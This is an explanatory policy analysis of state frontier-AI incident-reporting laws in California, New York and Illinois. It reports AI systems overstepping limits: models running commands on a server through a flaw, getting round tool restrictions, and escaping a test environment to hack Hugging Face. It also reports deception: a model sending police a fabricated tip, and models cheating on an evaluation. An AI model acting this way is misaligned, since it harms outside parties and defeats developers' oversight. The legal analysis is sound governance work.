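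The table's Illinois entry for IEMA-OHS includes the internal-use question because the agency's reporting system must include it, but the sentence that creates the 72-hour duty lists only the other three items. In practice, one form may serve both Illinois offices.

These reports can be very short. "Our model kept a furnace running after an operator told it to stop, and a technician suffered burns" would be a reasonable attempt at the plain statement. The required items do not include the model's name, the cause of the failure or what the company has done about it, though the offices may be able to ask for more on their forms.

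A short first report makes sense at 72 hours, when engineers may not yet know the cause. But if they find it later, none of the three laws requires the developer to report it. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report.

### Would Anthropic's October 2026 report have met the definition?

The invented incident clearly fits the definition because someone suffers burns. Real incidents are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of action that its Claude models should not have taken on real websites and with their own tools. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for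 fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages and had reached a page about the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The tip went to spam,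 and the police did not investigate it.

Weight theft is the easiest category to rule out, since none of the four behaviours involved access to Claude's weights. Catastrophic harm seems almost as unlikely to apply. Running commands on someone else's server without permission may resemble a small cyberattack, but the impact was minimal and far below the law's thresholds.

Whether the incident counts as loss of control is more debatable. The laws do not define the phrase, and a model that breaks into a server during a routine test is not fully under control in an ordinary sense. But the category also requires death or bodily injury, and both are unlikely given Anthropic's assessment of the impact.

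The remaining category is deception of the developer. The false tip was deceptive, but it went to the police, not Anthropic. The link-shortening comes closer because the model was getting around a limit on its own tool, but a workaround is not necessarily a deception, and this one would also have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic considers the October cases significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September, and it found that even in those incidents Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions".

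The exclusion for evaluations would probably not help Anthropic if the other conditions were met, because a test of example tasks on random web pages is not designed to elicit deception.

The reporting duty may also not apply to Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The duty covers only frontier models, and Haiku 4.5 may have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller foundation models but do not require it. New York's reporting section neither requires nor encourages such reports.

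Based on Anthropic's published account, the incident doesn't clearly fit any of the four categories, though deception is the most arguable. This is an interpretation of that account, not a finding by Cal OES or a court, and someone with access to the full logs might disagree.

Whether or not the case was reportable, its dates illustrate how the deadlines differ. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The public report followed 11 days later, on 9 October. If this had been a critical safety incident, with all three laws in force and every deadline running from the discovery, the New York and Illinois reports would have been due on 1 October and the California report on 13 October. A company that first told the authorities on 9 October would have met California's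 deadline but missed the other two by more than a week.

Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Most of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Even with a deadline of one hour after discovery, the police would not have heard about the incident until late September.

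### Is the definition too narrow?

Critics say the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow because it leaves out near misses and most lesser harms. Their best evidence is an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked the platform, reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, adds that the models collaborated through messaging boards without human involvement.

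Two AI models escaped their developer's control and attacked another company, but California decided that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that not enacting his broader 2024 bill had been a mistake.

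OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. California's attorney general then investigated and sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If the state's view of the threshold is right, SB 53's reporting rule would not have alerted the state to the attack had OpenAI kept quiet.

Lesser harms can fall outside the definition, even when somebody dies. For example, a patient could die after following a chatbot's bad medical advice without anyone having lost control of the model or stolen its weights. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader here because it includes deaths that an AI system causes indirectly. But the American definition is slightly broader on near misses because it includes deception that has not yet hurt anyone.

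The case for a narrow definition is that it keeps reports useful. Models often misbehave in small ways, and if every workaround like Claude's link-shortening required a report within 72 hours, serious cases could get lost among trivial ones. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem in companies' own monitoring, where staff must spend time checking which of many alerts are real. A state office with a few AI specialists would struggle more with this than a company with hundreds.

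A narrow definition is also easier to apply. Companies can usually tell whether someone has been hurt, but they could dispute what counts as a near miss, and cautious ones would report every possible case to protect themselves.

This is a good reason not to require urgent reports of every odd thing a model does, but a weaker reason to leave out an event like the Hugging Face attack. Only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, and if they had so many escapes of that kind that a state office could not read all the reports, the state would badly need to know. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for this.

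Legislators could widen the definition by dropping the injury requirement for weight theft and for loss of control that leads a model to break into outside systems, while still excluding minor workarounds. They could also require developers to report near misses on a slower schedule. Large developers already send quarterly summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, but those need not list every near miss.

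Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, which they expect to become more frequent and more consequential. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

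OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, now wants the law to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for events such as break-ins. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards may still be necessary. Monitoring would help companies notice break-ins that they would otherwise miss and so could not report, even under a wider definition of an incident.

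## What happens to a report once the state has it?

Every office that receives incident reports from developers must review them, and in Illinois the attorney general must review them too. The offices can choose whether to review reports from members of the public.

None of the three laws defines a review. The reviewing office has no deadline and does not have to reach a finding, reply to the company or warn anyone. A California State Assembly analysis says SB 53's reporting system aims to track and address severe events promptly, but the law leaves Cal OES to decide what addressing them involves. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

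### Can an office demand more information?

A first report does not have to name the model or explain the failure, so a conscientious official will usually have questions. After the hypothetical furnace incident, for example, state officials would want to know whether other laboratories were using the same model.

The reporting sections of SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not authorize any office to compel the developer to answer questions about an incident, inspect its premises or order it to withdraw the model. No provision of the Illinois Act grants these powers either. In New York, DIGIT can partly fill this gap by issuing regulations that require further reporting.

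Two provisions in Illinois offer modest help. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires a large developer to name a contact person to receive inquiries from IEMA-OHS and other government bodies, and to give IEMA-OHS and the attorney general access to its independent auditor's report on request. But the contact person only has to receive the inquiries, and the company can redact the audit report. IEMA-OHS can inspect a hospital's radioactive materials, but the Illinois Act gives it no similar power over a frontier developer.

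Other state laws give the attorneys general more power. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, subpoena records on matters within their jurisdiction. New York's Executive Law lets its attorney general issue subpoenas to investigate persistent fraud or illegality in business, and the Illinois Consumer Fraud Act gives similar power to investigate deceptive practices. An attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction, which might stop a company from offering a dangerous model. California went ahead with its investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack even though the state had decided that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

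The receiving offices' power to investigate is less certain. DFS has subpoena powers under New York's Financial Services Law, but the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, and a developer could argue that powers meant for banks and insurers do not apply to the Act. It is also unclear whether Cal OES could use the general power of California's department heads.

This usually won't matter, because a company that expects to deal with the same office for years will probably answer its questions voluntarily. But if the company has something to hide, the office that read the report would need help from the attorney general, who in California and New York may not have seen it.

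### How does the attorney general find out?

In Illinois, the company sends its report straight to the attorney general. In New York, DIGIT "shall consider" passing it on, as appropriate. Davis Wright Tremaine describes this decision as discretionary, and DIGIT would comply with the law if it considered passing the report on and decided not to. In California, Cal OES does not even have to consider it. It may send reports to "appropriate state agencies", which surely include the attorney general's justice department.

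In the version of the California text reproduced by CounselStack, both the attorney general and Cal OES may transmit incident reports to others, although developers send these reports only to Cal OES. Someone could argue that the attorney general must therefore have a right to see the reports, since the attorney general couldn't transmit them otherwise.

A simpler explanation is that the wording is left over from the drafts in which the attorney general received every report. The same sentence covers warnings from company employees, which do go to the attorney general, so the power has some use even if Cal OES never shares an incident report. Under either explanation, Cal OES has no stated duty to hand anything over.

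These differences matter most when a company misreports. If a developer tells the state that its model ignored a stop command, but tells customers that the model always obeys such commands, prosecutors in Illinois will have both statements. In New York, DIGIT would have to notice the mismatch and decide to tell the attorney general. The company's quarterly summaries, which DIGIT also receives, may help it notice, but its staff will not be preparing a lawsuit and may not be looking for false statements.

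An official may not be able to tell from a report whether it was filed late. The deadline runs from when the developer learned of the incident, but the report must give only the date of the incident, not the date the developer learned of it. In the furnace case, a report filed on 11 March about an injury on 5 March looks late under a 72-hour rule, but it was on time because the developer only heard about the injury on 8 March. A developer that had known since 5 March could file an identical report. To tell the two apart, an official would need emails or logs, or at least a form with a question about when the developer learned of the incident. The offices could add that question themselves when they design their forms.

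No arrangement directly identifies a company that files no reports. But an attorney general who holds the reports can check a news story or an employee's warning against them in a few minutes. In California, the attorney general would first have to ask Cal OES whether a report exists.

A company could also give different accounts to different states. It might file a frank report in Illinois within 72 hours and a softer one in California 12 days later, after its lawyers had worked on the wording. Only someone with both reports could notice the difference, and none of the laws requires the states to compare them.

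The drawbacks of Illinois's approach are that two offices must read every report, each may assume the other is following up, and companies may write more guardedly for a prosecutor. It is still the best of the three for catching misreporting, because the office that can sue receives every report, whether or not another official has spotted a problem. New York and California could get most of the same benefit without changing their laws if DIGIT and Cal OES had a policy of forwarding every incident report to their state's attorney general.

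### Who else can see the report?

All three laws allow the offices to share incident reports more widely, but on different terms.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may pass on incident reports | Cal OES and attorney general | DIGIT | IEMA-OHS and attorney general |
| Possible recipients | Governor, legislature, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities | Governor, legislature, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
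| Trade secret and security risks | Must strongly consider | May consider | Must strongly consider |
| Power to pass on internal-use risk summaries | None stated | Yes | None stated |

None of these recipients has a right to a report. A governor can probably get one anyway, since the offices that receive reports are part of the governor's administration, but legislators would have a harder time.

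The risks that officials must or may weigh are the same everywhere: those to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Officials told to "strongly consider" these risks can still share a report. For example, if a report describes how a thief copied a model's weights, Cal OES could reasonably send it to the Federal Bureau of Investigation the same day but decline to share it with 120 state legislators.

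New York also gives DIGIT reasons to share reports. The text published by the New York State Senate suggests that the office consider the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies. California and Illinois mention only reasons for caution. A California official could face awkward questions about the law's warnings if a shared report later leaked, but would break no rule by sharing nothing.

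The internal-use risk summaries are more sensitive because they concern models that the public may not know exist. California and Illinois limit access to staff with a "specific need to know", and New York limits it to staff "authorized to know". Illinois requires both IEMA-OHS and the attorney general to protect these summaries, so legislators evidently expected the attorney general to see some of them, even though developers send them only to IEMA-OHS.

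### Can the public see it?

The public has no right to see an incident report. All three laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public-records law, which normally lets anyone request government documents. Such an exemption usually lets an office refuse requests for these documents but does not forbid the office to publish them. The company can also publish its own account, as Anthropic did in October.

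Illinois has the longest list of exemptions, which also covers unredacted audit reports, auditors' notes and work papers, and reports from employees. The exemption for employee reports appears to cite the wrong section. It covers reports made under Section 30, which only explains how the act fits with other laws, but the rules on employee reports are in Section 20. A court would probably read the exemption as legislators intended, but an employee deciding whether to contact the state might still want the text corrected.

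The exemptions cover only the reports themselves, so an office might have to rely on ordinary public-records exemptions to withhold its own emails about an incident. The report exemptions also do not clearly cover a 24-hour warning to someone other than the receiving office. In the furnace case, a journalist might learn more by requesting the fire department's record of the call than by requesting the formal report from IEMA-OHS.

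Under New York's law, a report stays exempt from the state's public-records law after DIGIT sends it to another government body. That exemption does not limit what another state, such as Ohio, or a federal agency must release, although the federal Freedom of Information Act has its own exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information.

### What will the annual reports contain?

For most people, the annual reports will be the main official source on AI incidents. Each office that receives incident reports must produce anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. California's date of 1 January 2027 is most naturally read as the start of the duty rather than a deadline, so Cal OES's first report could appear at any time that year. New York's duty begins a year later. Illinois requires its first report by 1 January 2029, and that report could cover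 two years of incidents.

California's report needs to contain only the incident information. New York's and Illinois's reports must also include relevant developments, any changes to the law that the office recommends, and anything else it considers relevant to frontier model safety. All three must leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

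In California and Illinois, the annual report goes to the governor and the legislature. In New York, it goes to the governor and eight legislators: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior members of two technology committees. When Hochul signed the original act, the GRC Report described the annual reports as a way to show the public more clearly how companies govern their systems. The incident-reporting provisions do not require DIGIT to publish the annual reports, but the exemptions do not cover them, so people should be able to request them.

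Reports will be difficult to anonymize with so few companies. If Cal OES reports one incident involving an industrial furnace, and newspapers have already covered a furnace accident, removing the developer's name will not conceal its identity. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, recommends replacing narrative with standard categories, each broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. A rare combination of narrow categories can identify a company, but categories that are too broad hide the differences that make the data useful. With perhaps five large developers and a narrow definition of an incident, a state may have no categories that avoid both problems, and its report could contain only a single number, possibly zero.

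An official count of zero critical safety incidents would be easy to misread, because the year could still have included several attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

### Should the reports be secret?

Companies may report more honestly if they expect confidentiality. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where fear of exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting. The definition of a critical safety incident leaves a lot to a company's judgement, especially when a model deceives its developer, so a company that expected its reports to become public would have a reason not to report unclear cases. Some reports would also be dangerous to publish. An account of how a model got past its monitoring could help someone else cause the same failure, and a report of stolen weights might reveal a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed.

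But confidentiality is only part of what makes people report honestly. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes the European Union's aviation system, which removes identifying details from reports and follows a "just culture", in which people are generally not punished for honest mistakes. The state AI laws offer confidentiality without that protection. A company worried about reporting has more to fear from prosecution than from publicity, so confidentiality does little to reassure it.

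The case for disclosure starts with the purpose of these laws. *Trust but Verify* traces SB 53's approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned, and explains that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly presents disclosure as a way to gather the information that later policy will need. If only a few officials see the evidence, outside researchers cannot test the officials' conclusions, and voters cannot tell whether Cal OES responded to a serious incident or only filed the report.

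Secrecy also stops developers from learning from each other. If one company's model finds a way to switch off its own logging, the other companies need to know that week, and a yearly total will not help them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, proposes a dedicated body through which AI companies could share incident details, anonymised and with limited access to protect proprietary information. Such a body could inform companies much sooner than an annual report, but it would still not inform the public.

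*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses governments partly on whether they have published official records of how they received or handled specific AI incidents. Aggregated annual reports would arguably not meet this criterion.

A better compromise would be to keep reports confidential at first and later publish basic facts such as the company's name, the date, the kind of harm, and the state's response. Technical details could stay secret as long as they remained dangerous. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, publishes detailed findings that name the airline, and people in aviation still report safety problems. The AI laws also let companies publish their frameworks with redactions, so legislators have accepted that a document can be partly public.

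### Could New York share reports with other states?

California, New York and Illinois will each receive reports directly from developers, but the other 47 states will not, even though people there use the same models. Keshav Narayan's 2026 article for the legal website Lawfare, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York send confidential reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

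Narayan is concerned about models that companies run internally, which can be more advanced than their public products and have fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI was running the agents without the usual blocks on high-risk cyber activity because it was testing their abilities. The quarterly internal-use summary may be the only regular warning a state receives about such a model.

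Under such a scheme, a developer would file with DIGIT as usual, and DIGIT would decide whether to place the document on the platform for regulators elsewhere to read. The RAISE Act appears to allow this already, because DIGIT may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase that is not limited to bodies in New York. The choice of DFS helps because a financial regulator has established ways of exchanging confidential files with its counterparts. Emergency agencies such as Cal OES and IEMA-OHS do not supervise financial firms and would have no obvious place on the same platform.

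The harder legal question is whether other states could keep the reports confidential. One example of how a shared platform can handle this is the Nationwide Mortgage Licensing System and Registry (NMLS), which state regulators use to license mortgage and other financial businesses. Under the federal statute on GovInfo, confidential information keeps its legal protections after someone submits it to NMLS. The statute also overrides any state open-records law that would protect the information less, as FindLaw's copy of *12 U.S.C. § 5111* shows. If these rules applied to AI reports, Ohio's financial regulator could read a report from New York without having to release it under Ohio law.

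They might not apply, however. According to NMLS's *MSB Call Report Information Sharing*, the statute permits sharing with officials who oversee mortgages or financial services. An Ohio bank examiner who read about a possible biological weapon would want to tell the state's health department, but the federal protection might not cover that disclosure. A developer could also argue that Congress wrote these rules for financial licensing, not AI incidents. Another platform could have different rules, but it would need equally strong protection against other states' open-records laws.

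Sharing would depend on DIGIT's willingness, whatever platform it used. Other states would have no right to the reports, and a new superintendent could stop sending them. New York could not count on receiving anything in return, because the sharing provisions in California and Illinois do not mention other states. Each additional reader would also increase the risk of a leak, which is a serious objection when a report describes the dangerous abilities of an unreleased model.

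DIGIT could limit that risk by sharing incident reports widely but sharing internal-use summaries only when another state has a particular reason to see one. A state without a frontier AI law could still use an incident report to prepare its emergency services or investigate a company under its consumer protection law. It would have much less use for a routine quarterly summary.

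## What else must companies file, and who pays for the oversight?

Large frontier developers must send filings to the state even when nothing goes wrong. California, New York and Illinois all require summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. New York and Illinois also require registration, and Illinois requires a yearly independent audit starting in 2028.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
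|---|---|---|---|
| Office that receives internal-use risk summaries | Cal OES | DFS (DIGIT) | IEMA-OHS |
| Default schedule | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Who can set another schedule | Developer | Developer, if DIGIT agrees | Developer, but perhaps only if IEMA-OHS agrees |
| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
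| Fee for large developers | None | Pro rata share of costs | Pro rata share of costs |

Smaller frontier developers have none of these duties. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could train a model as capable as any on the market, and it would file nothing with any state office in a year without a reportable safety incident.

Large developers publish their frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, and none of the three laws requires them to send copies to the receiving office. An official who wants to compare a confidential summary with the company's public promises has to look them up on the company's website.

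### What goes into an internal-use risk summary?

The laws specify very little about what the summary must contain. The California provision, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* quotes in full, requires "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, and the other two states use the same phrase. A helpful summary would name the model, explain what employees use it for, and describe the tests, the results and the safeguards. But a company could write only two sentences, saying that it assessed its models and found the risk to be low, and it would be hard to show that this was not a summary.

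The word "any" means that companies have to summarise only the assessments they have made, and this provision does not oblige them to make a new one each quarter. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), from a radio station in western New York, inaccurately describes the duty as filing "quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks". How often companies make assessments depends on their frameworks, in which they must explain how they assess risk from internal use. If a company's framework provides for one assessment a year, three of the four quarterly filings may contain nothing new.

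It is unclear whether a company with nothing new to report must write to the office. The offices should ask for a short note in that case, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the company had no assessment that quarter or missed a filing.

DIGIT has the most power to make the summaries useful. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the rulemaking authority of DIGIT's parent department as broad, so DIGIT could probably prescribe what a summary must cover, and perhaps how companies should assess the risk. Cal OES and IEMA-OHS can put questions on their submission forms, but a company might argue that it doesn't have to answer them.

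The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers private statements, so a company that used a summary to hide a danger it knew about could break the law. The right to redact covers only documents that a company publishes, so it does not apply to these summaries. That limit may not achieve much, since a company writes its own summary and can leave things out.

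None of the laws defines "internal use". Lending a model to outside experts mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so it requires no transparency report, but it is not obviously internal use either. The developer's own staff will usually be using the same model, so the summary should cover it.

### How often do the summaries arrive, and who reads them?

In California, a large developer can replace the three-month default with "another reasonable schedule" by telling Cal OES in writing. Cal OES could object that one summary a year is not reasonable, but it has no veto. In New York, the developer must request a different schedule and get DIGIT's agreement.

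The Illinois General Assembly's text lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule and communicate it in writing "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". It is unclear whether the agency must agree to the schedule itself or only to the updates. If only to the updates, a developer could choose a yearly schedule on its own, and IEMA-OHS would have a say only when the developer wanted to change it.

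The grammar slightly favours the developer. New York's provision has a comma that Illinois's lacks, in "as appropriate, and agreed upon by the office", which makes the agreement apply to the schedule rather than the updates. Illinois also uses California's verb, "specified", where New York has "requested". On the other hand, it would be odd to let the agency veto a change to the schedule but not the schedule itself. Most likely, someone combined the California and New York sentences without noticing the problem. Until a court or the legislature settles the question, a company that wants a different schedule in Illinois should ask IEMA-OHS first.

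Developers must also tell the Illinois attorney general about any alternative schedule, but they send the summaries only to IEMA-OHS. The attorney general will therefore know when a summary is due but may not see it.

New York may end up determining how often companies report in all three states. A company that has to write a summary for DIGIT every quarter would save little work by sending it to Cal OES only once a year. It might still prefer the yearly schedule so that fewer people see sensitive information. But yearly summaries would be much less useful, because a company could build a model, use it internally for months and release it before Cal OES had read anything about it.

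Each office must restrict the summaries to staff who need or have authority to see them. The New York and Illinois provisions both refer to "personnel", which leaves some doubt about whether an office could show a summary to a university scientist advising it. An office with few AI specialists may well want to do that. DIGIT must also consider sending summaries to New York's attorney general.

The laws require the offices to review developers' incident reports but don't require them to review the summaries. In *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026), the law firm Davis Polk expects the New York office to review companies' risk assessments, and the office would have little reason to collect them otherwise. Still, an overworked office could legally leave a summary unread.

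### What is in a disclosure statement?

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois, even partly, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and pays its share of the costs. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) and the Illinois provision ask for almost identical details:

- the company's name and every other name it does business under;
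- its main address and any offices in the state;
- its owners;
- a first, second and third contact person, the first of whom must receive inquiries from government bodies.

The ownership rules depend on whether the company is publicly traded. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only those who own at least 50%, and often nobody does.

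Companies do not have to name their models in the statement, which is odd because they must renew it whenever ownership of "the frontier model" changes. Both offices can ask for more information, however, and a list of models, including those used internally, would be an obvious addition to the form.

Companies must also renew the statement after any material change to the information in it. Otherwise, the statement lasts two years in New York and one year in Illinois. Neither law defines a material change or sets a number of days for reporting one. The sale of a 30% stake surely counts, but a new third contact person might not.

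Both offices must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details. They do not have to publish the ownership details. A journalist could try requesting the disclosure statements, because the public-records exemptions for incident reports and internal-use summaries do not cover them.

New companies may have trouble filing on time. A start-up that first passes $500 million in revenue in December becomes a large developer on 1 January, and neither law provides a grace period. It would need to have a statement on file that same day, possibly before its accountants had totaled the year's revenue.

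California does not require a disclosure statement, as Davis Polk notes. Cal OES therefore has no official list of the companies that should send it summaries, and it may not notice when a company sends nothing. Once New York and Illinois publish their lists, Cal OES can check the filings it receives against them.

### Does registration amount to a licence?

Registration resembles a licence in that operating without it is illegal, it expires, and it costs money. The offices also decide what information the statement must contain, so they could argue that a company has not validly filed if it leaves questions unanswered.

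But neither law requires a company to pass a safety test before registering, or expressly allows the office to refuse a complete statement or to suspend or revoke one later. A company that accurately names its owners and pays its share meets the requirement, even if its model is dangerous. By contrast, DFS's BitLicense for cryptocurrency businesses is a real licence, because the department examines each applicant and can turn it down.

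So I would call this registration, not licensing. The penalty also supports that reading, because an office can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, but the registration provisions do not let it shut down the model. DIGIT might try to add safety conditions by rule, but a developer would have a good argument that the legislature required only a filing.

Registration is useful because DIGIT will know which companies owe it a summary each quarter and whom to call if one doesn't arrive. The published lists may also put some pressure on companies, since a hospital or bank might hesitate to buy from a developer that isn't on them.

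StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports on a proposal that would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models, and could limit the computing resources those companies use. A power to limit computing would be much closer to licensing than anything in the current RAISE Act.

### What will the Illinois audit check?

Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

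The act requires an audit only of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, false statements and redactions. The rules on incident reports, registration and whistleblowers are in other sections. Some summaries describe the audit more broadly. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering compliance with the act's obligations, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) refers to substantial compliance with the act.

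An auditor may still look at how a company handles incidents, because the company's framework must describe this and Section 10 requires the company to comply with its framework. But the auditor would check whether the company followed that framework, not whether it met the state's 72-hour deadline.

The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether the models are safe. A company that sets a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous can pass the audit if it applies that threshold faithfully. The audit is mainly useful for catching a company whose published framework looks impressive but has little effect on what its engineers do.

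#### Who may carry it out?

The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

Under these rules, the developer chooses its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The law does not require companies to change auditors periodically, and it does not define "financial interest". An auditing firm that also earns large consulting fees from the developer has a reason to be lenient, but it could argue that those fees are not a financial interest because it owns no stake in the developer. The New York proposal would address part of this problem by requiring state-licensed audits, according to StateScoop.

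The Illinois law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". "Generally accepted auditing standards" ordinarily refers to standards for auditing company accounts. Accountants' methods for checking that a procedure exists and that staff follow it will work for parts of a framework, but they are less useful for deciding whether a company properly tested a model for its ability to evade oversight.

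The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

#### What does the report contain?

The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements where there are deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority. The rest of the report covers the audit's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

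Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to IEMA-OHS and the attorney general. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company that hires its auditor late in 2028 might not publish anything until 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit before the audit requirement takes effect.

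#### Can the state see the full report?

IEMA-OHS and the attorney general can request access to the auditor's report, but the same redactions apply. As the law is written, then, they would see only what the company has already published. A request could still be useful if the company never sent its copy, or if officials wanted to challenge a redaction as unnecessary.

A company cannot redact a finding that it broke its own framework just because the finding is embarrassing. But it might redact the details needed to understand the finding. If the report said that the company "did not complete [redacted] before deploying [redacted]", officials would know that the company had missed a step, but not whether that step was getting a signature or testing for biological weapons risk.

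The auditor can partly make up for this. Section 10 requires redactions to be necessary, and the auditor sees the full documents, so checking the redactions in a company's framework is part of the audit. But the company redacts the audit report after the auditor finishes it, so nobody independent checks those redactions unless the following year's auditor does.

The law's public-records exemptions cover unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the two offices, so its drafters evidently thought the offices might hold some. A company could give them the full report voluntarily, or the attorney general could try to subpoena it.

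I think this is the weakest part of the Illinois audit. Companies have good reasons to keep security details off their websites, but much weaker reasons to withhold them from a state agency that already receives their confidential risk summaries. The legislature could fix this by letting a few officials read the full report on the company's premises, under the same restrictions as the auditor.

### Who pays?

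In New York and Illinois, large developers pay for administering the law. New York's DFS must charge them "pro rata shares" of its operating expenses for the act, including indirect costs. Illinois's IEMA-OHS charges each one its pro rata share of the estimated cost for the current year, plus any deficit from earlier years. Smaller frontier developers pay nothing, although both agencies must also handle their incident reports.

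Neither law defines "pro rata". The phrase means "in proportion", but the laws do not specify in proportion to what. The simplest method would be an equal split. As an invented example, suppose an office spends $5 million a year on the law:

| Number of large developers | Each one's share under an equal split |
|---|---|
| 5 | $1,000,000 |
| 10 | $500,000 |

The saving with ten companies would probably be smaller, because they would send twice as many summaries as five and the office might need more staff. If the office's budget rose to $8 million, each company would pay $800,000.

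Splitting the cost in proportion to revenue would give very different results. If one of the five companies earned 80% of their combined revenue and the other four earned 5% each, the largest would pay $4 million and the others $250,000 each. The office would also have to decide which revenue to count. A technology conglomerate that earns most of its money from advertising or online shopping would prefer a method that counted only its AI revenue.

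Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense* describes an earlier DFS proposal to charge cryptocurrency companies four times a year, plus a final charge, all scaled to company size. DFS need not use the same method for AI, but the proposal suggests that an equal split is not a safe assumption. DIGIT can settle the question by regulation. IEMA-OHS has no general rulemaking power, so a developer might find its method easier to challenge.

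The Illinois rule on deficits could also require companies to pay for a year before they became large developers. Suppose IEMA-OHS estimates its costs at $5 million for 2027 but spends $6 million, and the number of large developers then grows from five to ten. Under an equal split, each of the ten would owe $100,000 towards the 2027 deficit, including the five new ones. If the agency instead spends less than it estimated, the law does not require it to return the difference, and its fees are generally nonrefundable.

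It is unclear whether the charges can cover the attorneys general's costs. In New York, the department that houses DIGIT imposes the charges to cover the costs of "administering" the law's obligations, which probably don't include the attorney general's lawsuits. The case for including some of the attorney general's costs is stronger in Illinois, because that office must review every incident report and advise IEMA-OHS.

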